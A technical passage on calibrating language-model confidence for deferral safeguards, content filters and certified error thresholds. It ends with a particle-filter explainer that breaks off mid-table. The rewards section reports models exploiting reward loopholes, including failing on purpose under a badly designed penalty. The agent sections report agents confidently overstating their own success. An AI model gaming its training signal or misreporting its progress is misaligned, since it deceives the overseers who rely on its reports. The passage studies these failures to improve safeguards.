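Early results from Kadavath and colleagues were encouraging. They tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of which had no training beyond predicting text. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the answer options were lettered. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

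P(True) was a harder test because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. It still separated right answers from wrong ones, and it improved when the prompt included several of the model's own attempts at the question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained to do this on trivia partly predicted which arithmetic and coding problems it would solve, but its probabilities on those problems were poorly calibrated, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have produced a different error rate on code.

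"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" looked only briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. These models seemed miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with a single constant made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a similar loss of calibration in a much stronger model after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

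GPT-4's token probabilities remained useful despite a loss of calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested the model on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. The questions were all multiple-choice, the format best suited to token probabilities.

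### What post-training does to confidence

Later studies mostly agree that post-training inflates confidence. *DiCal* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found this. An operator can correct the confidence scores if training only inflates them, but not if it also changes their order.

Moon compared four families of small open models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, both calibration error and AUROC were nearly the same as before preference optimisation. The training had made the confidence scores more extreme but left the ranking of answers by confidence largely intact, which fits what Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022.

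Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's scores by a single constant, does not always fully correct overconfidence. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models trained with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, were overconfident at medium and high confidence, and temperature scaling corrected only part of the error. Answers in the high-confidence range, where a safeguard accepts cases, were still wrong more often than their scores implied.

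Training a model to reason at length also changes the point in a solution at which its confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems, each with a different method. The supervised fine-tuning copy imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model. The reinforcement learning copy earned a reward for each correct final answer. The distillation copy wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token in them. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

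The second column of the table shows how well the model's confidence ranked problems before it had written anything. The last two columns show accuracy when many solutions vote and the most common answer is chosen. One counts every solution, and the other counts only the most confident tenth. All figures are averages over four maths tests.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
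|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Its AUROC was 0.255 on the largest test, which had 500 problems. A safeguard that deferred low-confidence problems before the copy began reasoning would have deferred the ones it was most likely to solve. Reversing the confidence scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.745, higher than any other copy's, but the operator would first have to discover the inversion by testing the copy on problems with known answers.

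The same copy had the most useful confidence of the four once the solutions were complete. Its token probabilities became informative only after it had committed to an approach. The distilled copy's confidence was useful early on, but later it was sometimes higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. The supervised copy's confidence was most useful partway through, for abandoning weak solutions. On one competition test, abandoning enough of them to cut token use to 30% of the original amount raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

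These results come from one small model tested only on mathematics, and two of the four tests have just 30 problems each, so the size of the effects may not hold elsewhere. But an operator who has validated a signal at the end of a model's reasoning has no grounds for assuming that it works at the beginning.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence has no effect on the payment, so nothing discourages a model from writing 99% every time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed a reward, called RLCR, that subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

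$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

A correct answer stated at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1. At a confidence of 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears when $q$ equals $p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

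*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, although both reward honest probabilities. Suppose correctness and the logarithmic penalty are weighted equally, and the model would get a question right half the time. An honest attempt with a confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero has a reward of 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose, as it does whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Under the squared penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so failing on purpose is never better.

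Models do exploit loopholes in the rewards used to train their confidence reports. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards lowered accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions, where a model loses the least reward by giving up. Among rewards without this flaw, some still left models relatively overconfident and others relatively underconfident.

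The benefit of training models to state their confidence can extend beyond the subjects they were trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On graduate-level science questions and trivia, these models had lower calibration error than models trained with the best method that used a single confidence figure, though some miscalibration remained.

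### How often models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool, and a wrong answer costs points while an abstention does not. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, also publishes a hallucination rate for each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

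$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a hallucination rate of about 69%. This rate can be worked out from its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1, but less than a quarter as many incorrect ones.

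The best models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. The current version is harder because the company has removed questions that had become too easy. But progress has been uneven. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a developer's blog post, quoted rates on the earlier version of 28% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

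The hallucination rate measures abstention rather than calibration, because the test records whether a model answered but not how confident it was. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

A model's hallucination rate doesn't give its selective risk. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either gets wrong or abstains on, while the selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers. Suppose one model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly and 160 wrongly, and abstains on the other 160. Its hallucination rate is 160 out of 320, or 50%. A second model answers 300 correctly and 140 wrongly, and abstains on 560, so its hallucination rate is 140 out of 700, or 20%. The second model has the lower hallucination rate, but 32% of its answers are wrong, compared with 19% of the first model's.

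### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and small errors in confidence multiply. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.97 whatever happened before. An agent that puts the figure at 0.99 is wrong by only two percentage points per step. Over the whole task, it expects

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82, \quad\text{while the true figure is}\quad 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

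The error has grown to 28 points. A safeguard that checks every step against a threshold of 0.95 accepts all 20 steps, although nearly half the tasks fail.

Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their overall chance of success isn't simply the product of their chances at each step. Still, the example shows that a small overestimate at each step is enough to produce the gaps researchers have measured. Li, Yu and colleagues found that research agents halfway through a task reported an average confidence of 77%, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. Over 20 independent steps, those figures correspond to success chances of 0.987 and 0.943 per step.

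Coding agents have shown gaps of similar size. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A second instance of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, during it, and after reading the finished code. It could inspect the files but not run the tests.

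| Model | Predicted success, after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Relabelling could correct the inflated percentages, but it can't raise AUROCs this close to 0.5. Seeing the finished code seems to have made the predictions slightly worse at telling successes from failures. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, though they point the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task was. In one case, a reviewer who had not seen any code gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, a setting whose exact name was hard to find. The estimate made after reading a tidy solution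 was 82%, but that solution failed.

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's. For GPT, the size of the fall was not clearly related to whether the task succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (by 46 percentage points on average) than on those that failed (38 points). A safeguard triggered by falling confidence would therefore have been as likely to stop a task that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs rather than judge correctness lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. This change lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount, but it lowered Claude's and Gemini's more on failed tasks. Claude and Gemini may therefore have become better at distinguishing failures from successes, but the samples were too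 small to be sure.

Newer models do better at ranking, at least on simpler tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as controllers of a simulated person doing household chores. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the character drop an object. All eight models were overconfident, and late in a task they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. Yet the AUROC of their confidence in these progress reports ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. The models could check their reports against a written list of the visible objects and their states, whereas the code reviewers had to predict the results of tests they could not run.

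The models were less reliable at judging whether their latest action had changed anything. One picked up a mop and reported progress with 99% confidence. When the simulator made it drop the mop, the model reported that nothing had changed, again with 99% confidence. After reporting progress that had not happened, the models also became more confident that the whole task would succeed.

Yang and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence scores, which reduced the calibration error for every model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments about the latest action, the error dropped to 0.03%, but only because all the recalibrated scores fell into a single bin close to the model's average accuracy. Recalibration lost little information, because the original scores barely distinguished correct judgments from incorrect ones (their AUROC was 0.53, and chance is 0.5).

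Li, Yu and colleagues studied research agents that had to find obscure facts online or answer expert-level questions. Halfway through a run, no signal they tested, whether stated confidence or token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. By the end, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. The researchers attribute the increase to agents switching to new lines of search. On one set of web searches, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence in the middle of a run therefore often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped.

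On command-line tasks, where an agent's actions change files and are harder to abandon, switches were rarer and the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78. This supports the proposed explanation, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

Even the confidence reported at the end of a run, which had a good AUROC, missed many errors. With a threshold of 0.9, the research agents' final confidence flagged 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. But 62% of all runs failed, so by these averages roughly a third of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence still produced more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped.

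Training may make confidence more useful earlier in a task. Hathidara applied the squared penalty to every step, comparing the confidence stated at that step with whether the whole attempt succeeded. In a text-based household game, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The AUROC of its confidence in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward.

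Some of the agent's apparent foresight came from the step number and the length of its output. In recorded runs, a predictor using only these two factors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained confidence in two of three environments. After correcting for both factors, Hathidara still found an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 for the trained confidence, compared with roughly chance level before training. The improvement in the live game came mostly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and much less from telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Such a signal can help an operator decide at the outset which tasks to hand to a person, but it is much less useful for detecting that an attempt under way has gone wrong.

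## Error guarantees from test data, and the inputs that void them

An operator can measure the error rate among accepted cases by testing the model on questions with known answers, but a small test can understate the true rate by chance. Certifying a threshold uses the test result to set an upper limit on the true error rate, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. The limit applies only if future cases resemble the test cases.

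### Certifying a threshold

In certification, the operator corrects the confidence scores using labelled cases (cases whose right answer is known), then chooses a threshold and bounds the error rate among the accepted cases. The labelled cases have to be new to the system, because a model tends to do better on material it has already seen.

Suppose the system accepts 300 labelled cases and gets all of them right. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is $r$, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row is $(1-r)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when

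$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

A system with an error rate above about 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors on the test, so the operator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below that.

Now suppose it makes 6 errors in 300, an observed rate of 2%. The limit is the value of $r$ at which six or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{300}{k}\,r^k(1-r)^{300-k} = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r \approx 0.039.$$

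The certified limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is 3.9%, nearly twice the observed rate. The 95% describes how the method performs over many certifications, at most one in 20 of which would set the limit below the true rate. Both examples need 300 *accepted* cases, so an operator whose system defers half its cases has to label about 600.

Trying several thresholds on the same data weakens the guarantee, because each one adds another chance of a lucky result. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports that thresholds chosen only because they met an error target on the test data later exceeded it in up to 73% of trials. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 candidates, no errors in 300 then gives a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

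Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this penalty by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. A bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most the error rate allowed for a single test.

When no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, accepts no cases and reports the error rate as undefined, because an error rate of zero would look like a success.

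Kotte also shows that some targets are out of reach without many deferrals, however good the confidence signal is. Suppose 24% of a system's outputs are wrong and the target is 10%. In the best case the system defers only wrong outputs. If it defers a share $d$ of all cases, it needs

$$\frac{0.24-d}{1-d} \le 0.10, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge \frac{0.24-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 15.6\%.$$

Real signals also defer correct outputs, so the true figure will be higher. An operator can do this calculation before starting certification.

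### Certified deferral in small models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all running on one laptop. The models answered school science questions and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. For each of the 22 model-test pairs, Shen used 200 labelled questions to correct the confidence scores and certify a threshold, then checked the result on the remaining questions.

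Temperature scaling failed on eight of the 22 pairings because it can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, and these models were right less than half the time. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the score, so it can go below 0.5. On the science questions, it cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 1B from 0.69 to 0.03, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.26. That model answered 25.5% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.52, so the corrected scores were accurate mainly because they were low for almost every question.

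With a limit of 20% on the error rate, only three pairings received a certified threshold.

| Model and test | Questions accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three stayed within the limit on the remaining questions. The threshold made little difference on the science questions, since both models would have met the limit by answering everything. Confidence mattered only on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5 14B got 21.5% of all questions wrong and deferring more than half of the questions lowered the error rate to 14.2%.

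No pairing received a certificate at 10%, although Qwen2.5 14B's actual error rate on science was 8.1%, mainly because the labelled sample was too small. Even if a model accepts all 200 questions and the operator tries only one threshold, 12 errors give an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate, and 13 give 10.1%. A model with a true error rate of 8% would typically make 16 errors, so it could fail to get a certificate even though its true rate is below 10%.

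Shen then reused thresholds chosen for a 20% error rate on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested this way exceeded 20%, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong. Correcting each model's scores separately for the two tests reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. It didn't help Llama, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

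The labelled data can also be misleading. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100% and received a strong certificate. Shen shuffled the options before running the tests.

The study's results may also not carry over to free-form answers, because both tests are multiple-choice. All the models were compressed versions with at most 14 billion parameters, and Shen checked the effect of rewording the prompt using only three models and one test.

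### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The operator scores how poorly the correct answer to each labelled case fits according to the model, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it, and sorts the scores from best fit to worst. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th score. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no worse than the cut-off.

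If the new case is like the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 and therefore inside the set. For $n$ labelled cases and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its probabilities are calibrated.

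An operator can use these sets as a safeguard by accepting a case when its set contains exactly one answer and deferring it otherwise. But the 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, and the error rate among accepted cases can be much higher. Suppose the sets miss the correct answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and all 100 misses are among the 400 cases whose sets contain a single answer. The guarantee is still met, but a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

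*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how this rule performs with a 10% error target. The average error rate among accepted answers was 24.5% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 12.1% for one with 4 billion. The tests used unfamiliar inputs, which probably account for part of the excess.

Conformal risk control is closer to what a safeguard needs, because it sets a threshold that limits the average error among accepted cases. Kotte tried it on 716 combinations of model, task, confidence signal and error target, with targets of 20% or less. The most efficient of three statistical bounds certified a threshold for only 80, mostly on a data-extraction task that the models already did well. The certificates were reliable, however, and across five random splits of the data, one of 409 certified thresholds exceeded its error target on the held-out cases.

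All these methods assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and future cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this assumption, but a test set collected in spring and customer requests that arrive in autumn may not.

The guarantee also depends on the system staying the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions the same and changed only how the model ran, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save memory or by changing how randomly it chose words. Across eight models and four tests, guarantees computed under one configuration could substantially overstate how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer under another, though the size of the effect varied between models and tests. An operator who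 compresses a model should therefore repeat the certification.

### When the mix of cases changes

A certificate can fail even if the system stays exactly as accurate on every kind of case. Suppose 90% of accepted cases belong to group A, where 1% of answers are wrong, and 10% belong to group B, where 11% are wrong. The overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 11\% = 2\%.$$

Suppose also that the test was so large that the certified limit is practically 2%. Then the groups become equal in size, perhaps because the company has entered a new market. The error rate is now

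$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 11\% = 6\%,$$

while the certificate still reads 2%. If the accepted cases in both groups have similar confidence scores, the confidence log looks the same as before, and the additional errors are silent failures.

An operator who knows the new proportions can reweight the test cases. Counting each case from group B five times and each case from group A about 0.56 times gives the correct figure of 6%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to material without clear groups by giving more weight to labelled questions similar in meaning to the new ones. On a broad test of academic subjects, its sets contained the correct answer more reliably than those of standard conformal prediction. Reweighting still needs enough labelled cases from the group that has grown. In a test of 300 cases, only about 30 would come from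 group B, and they would carry half the weight in the new estimate. Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each group has not changed.

Certifying each group separately avoids the need to know the proportions, but *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* found that a cautious version gave up almost all coverage. Each group has fewer labelled cases, so its limit is looser and often misses the target. The operator also has to know which groups matter. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which certifies when a simple model may replace an expensive one, states that its guarantee holds on average and not within particular regions of the input.

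Kotte tested a more abrupt change by certifying thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as trivia followed by real search queries. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models got at least 40% wrong on every new dataset before any deferrals, so these were demanding tests. A method that adjusts the threshold as errors are discovered did no better, with 14 violations at every setting tried, but it cut the share of violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual.

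The adjusting method learns only from accepted cases, and Kotte proves that no such method can guarantee its error rate when the inputs can change arbitrarily, unless it accepts nothing. The inputs can change right after a threshold has proved safe, and the change shows up only after the system has made a run of errors. A monitor that also received the right answers for deferred cases stayed within the target error rate on all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it could not certify that rate. Getting those answers requires audits, covered in a later section.

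### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A changed mix is a milder problem than inputs on which the confidence signal itself stops working. Researchers studied this in image classifiers before language models came into wide use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data. Calibration got worse as the difference grew.

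Saeed and colleagues found the same weakness in small language models that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The table's first row shows the four reference tasks, including news topics and film reviews. The other rows show material that the researchers kept out of all training and calibration.

| Material | Accuracy, Qwen3 0.6B | Calibration error | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Calibration error |
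|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tasks | 73.3% | 0.18 | 91.1% | 0.08 |
| Banking requests, 77 categories | 18.4% | 0.47 | 55.4% | 0.40 |
| Financial tweets, 20 categories | 27.6% | 0.58 | 60.2% | 0.38 |

The new tasks are also harder because they have far more options, but confidence should have fallen along with accuracy. Training on the reference tasks and temperature scaling reduced the smaller model's calibration error to about 0.11 on both new tasks. But even among the 5% of answers in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong, so no practical threshold would have given the safeguard a low error rate.

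Saeed and colleagues then certified thresholds for a 10% error rate and counted violations in 27 tests, covering nine kinds of changed input with three training runs each. When the signal was the model's highest probability, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests and the larger model's in 5. A signal that also included the runner-up's probability and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3. One probable reason is that the same probability means something different with 4 options than with 77.

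An input's distance from the reference data predicted errors hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Deferring unfamiliar inputs would therefore be a weak safeguard, since some of them are easy and some familiar-looking inputs are hard. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining choice was wrong. Their full system, which combined several signals, still answered about 60% of these questions.

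A change in question difficulty alone can shift calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A correction fitted on easy questions would therefore raise the confidence scores, which would worsen overconfidence if harder questions followed.

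Confidence read from inside the model has the same problem. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on material like their training data, but that the gains did not consistently carry over to programming and factual questions.

### Content filters

Content filters are models that screen users' messages or a chatbot's replies for harmful material. Their inputs come from the public, so the operator has little control over how closely those inputs match the test data. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open filters on twelve benchmarks and found all of them poorly calibrated. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for screening users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% for screening replies (MD-Judge). Several filters gave most of their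 verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%.

Calibration error varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9% on one set of messages and 68% on another. A filter's calibration also depended on which chatbot it was screening. On replies to one set of harmful requests, WildGuard's error ranged from 9% for one chatbot to 37% for another, so an operator who replaces the chatbot may also need to retest the filter. Hostile inputs can also shift a filter's confidence. On one set of these inputs, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% for users' messages.

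Liu and colleagues found one reason for the unreliable scores: Llama Guard 3 was partly scoring the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. When they replaced replies with a blank space, which is harmless, the filter gave the blank replies an average probability of only 16% of being safe if the user's message was harmful, compared with 63% if it was harmless.

Correcting the scores helped much less in Liu and colleagues' study than in some others. They fitted temperature scaling on one small dataset and applied it to the rest, because an operator often has no labelled data for future inputs. WildGuard's average error on messages fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted the correction on half of the pooled items from seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half, and calibration error fell by a factor of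 2.8 to 6.0. Hu corrected general-purpose models rather than dedicated filters, but the closer match between fitting and test data probably explains much of the difference.

Hu measured a case like the example of groups A and B. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful, so the overall error rates were 46% for Llama and 32% for OLMo. If only 5% of items were harmful, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the same rates of wrong flags and misses would give overall error rates of 81% and 12%.

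OLMo 2 also had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but its confidence was a poor guide to which items a person should review. After OLMo 2 deferred the half of the items it was less confident about, it still got 25% of the rest wrong. Gemma 2 9B had a higher calibration error, but the same procedure cut its error rate from 17% to 8%.

Dedicated filters can miss harms outside their documented policies. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half the harmful items in Hu's test. Operators can look for this kind of failure by counting confident errors directly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of all items that a filter gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. Some of the filters that were best at separating harmful from harmless content did relatively badly on this measure.

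### Cascades of filters

Content filters can also work in a cascade, where a small filter passes uncertain cases to a larger one, as JEV does with GPT-6. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that, with corrected confidence scores, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter filter to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger filter's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

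Without good confidence scores, a cascade can defer far too many cases. *UniGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a small filter, each with a threshold tuned on development data. The version trained for calibrated confidence decided about three quarters of the test cases itself, while the other decided about two fifths. The second version's accuracy on the cases it decided was high only because it decided so few.

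Some filters have almost no usable threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that reasons in writing before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the researchers limited it to blocking 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A filter that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

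These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of confidence-based routing on such inputs as largely unexplored. The most detailed evidence is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses the probe's verdict when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the roughly 8% of requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every request.

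The probes were trained on short prompts, and some designs failed on very long ones. A standard design missed 10% of harmful requests in short prompts and 88% in long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in long ones. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A cascade might not have caught the harmful requests that the older design missed, because it sends a request to Gemini only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds.

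## How a particle filter's sample collapses

When a chatbot or content filter is confident and wrong, the reason is hard to find because its confidence results from billions of learned numbers. A particle filter can fail in a similar way, but it is simple enough to follow with arithmetic. The algorithm represents belief as a finite sample of hypotheses, called particles, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence. Engineers use particle filters to locate robots and track moving objects. A later section covers particle methods for language models.

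### A robot estimating its position

Suppose a warehouse robot has a map but no exact measurement of its position. Its software keeps 1,000 particles, each a possible position and heading. The spread of the particles can serve as a confidence signal. An operator might let the robot drive while most particles lie within half a metre of each other, and have it stop and call for help otherwise.

The filter repeats a cycle of prediction, weighting and resampling. In the prediction step, the robot drives forward one metre, and the software moves every particle one metre along its own heading. It also adds a small random error to each, because wheels slip. In general, the software draws the new state of particle $i$ from the distribution $P$ that describes how the state changes:

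$$x_t^{(i)} \sim P\bigl(x_t \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

The weighting step compares the particles with a measurement. A sensor reports the distance $y_t$ to the nearest shelf, and the map gives the distance $h(x)$ that the robot should measure from position $x$. The likelihood $g(y_t \mid x)$ is how probable the reading would be if the robot were at $x$. If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$,

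$$g(y_t \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(y_t-h(x))^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The software multiplies each particle's weight by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the weights of all $n$ particles add up to 1:

$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{w_{t-1}^{(i)}\,g(y_t \mid x_t^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{t-1}^{(j)}\,g(y_t \mid x_t^{(j)})}.$$

If $s$ is 20 cm, a particle that misses the reading by 20 cm has 61% of the likelihood of one that matches it exactly, and a particle that misses by 60 cm has about 1%.

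The total weight of the particles in an area is the filter's estimate of the probability that the robot is there. The weighted particles approximate the posterior, the probability of each position given the evidence. The approximation approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows, provided the software models the robot's motion and sensor correctly.

Resampling stops the filter from wasting computation on poor hypotheses. The software draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, and gives every new particle a weight of 1/1,000. Particles with high weights usually get several copies, and those with low weights usually disappear. The random errors in the next prediction step then move the copies apart.

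### Five particles and five measurements

Five particles with equal starting weights are enough to show how the weights concentrate. The table gives each particle's log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of its likelihood, relative to that of the best particle. The second column lists the corresponding misses for a sensor error of 20 cm.

| Particle | Miss | Log-likelihood | Weight after one measurement | Weight after five |
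|---|---|---|---|---|
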